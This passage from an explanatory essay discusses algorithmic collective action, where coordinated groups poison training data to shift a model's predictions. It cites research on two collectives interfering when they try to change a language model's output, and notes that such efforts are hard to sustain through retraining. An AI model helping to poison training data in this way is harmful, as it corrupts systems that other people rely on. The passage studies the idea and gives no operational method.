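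Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that when two groups could each change a language model's prediction with nearly 100% success on their own, their success could drop to nearly 25% when they acted at the same time. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows how each group can calculate a guaranteed level of success with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

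Any such group would also be hard to sustain. "Collective action is really hard," the researcher Alkhatib says in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), partly because people have to keep it up. With Likes, the group would have to continue through every retraining, while openly gay men who enjoy adverts for drag shows kept supplying the data the group was trying to remove.
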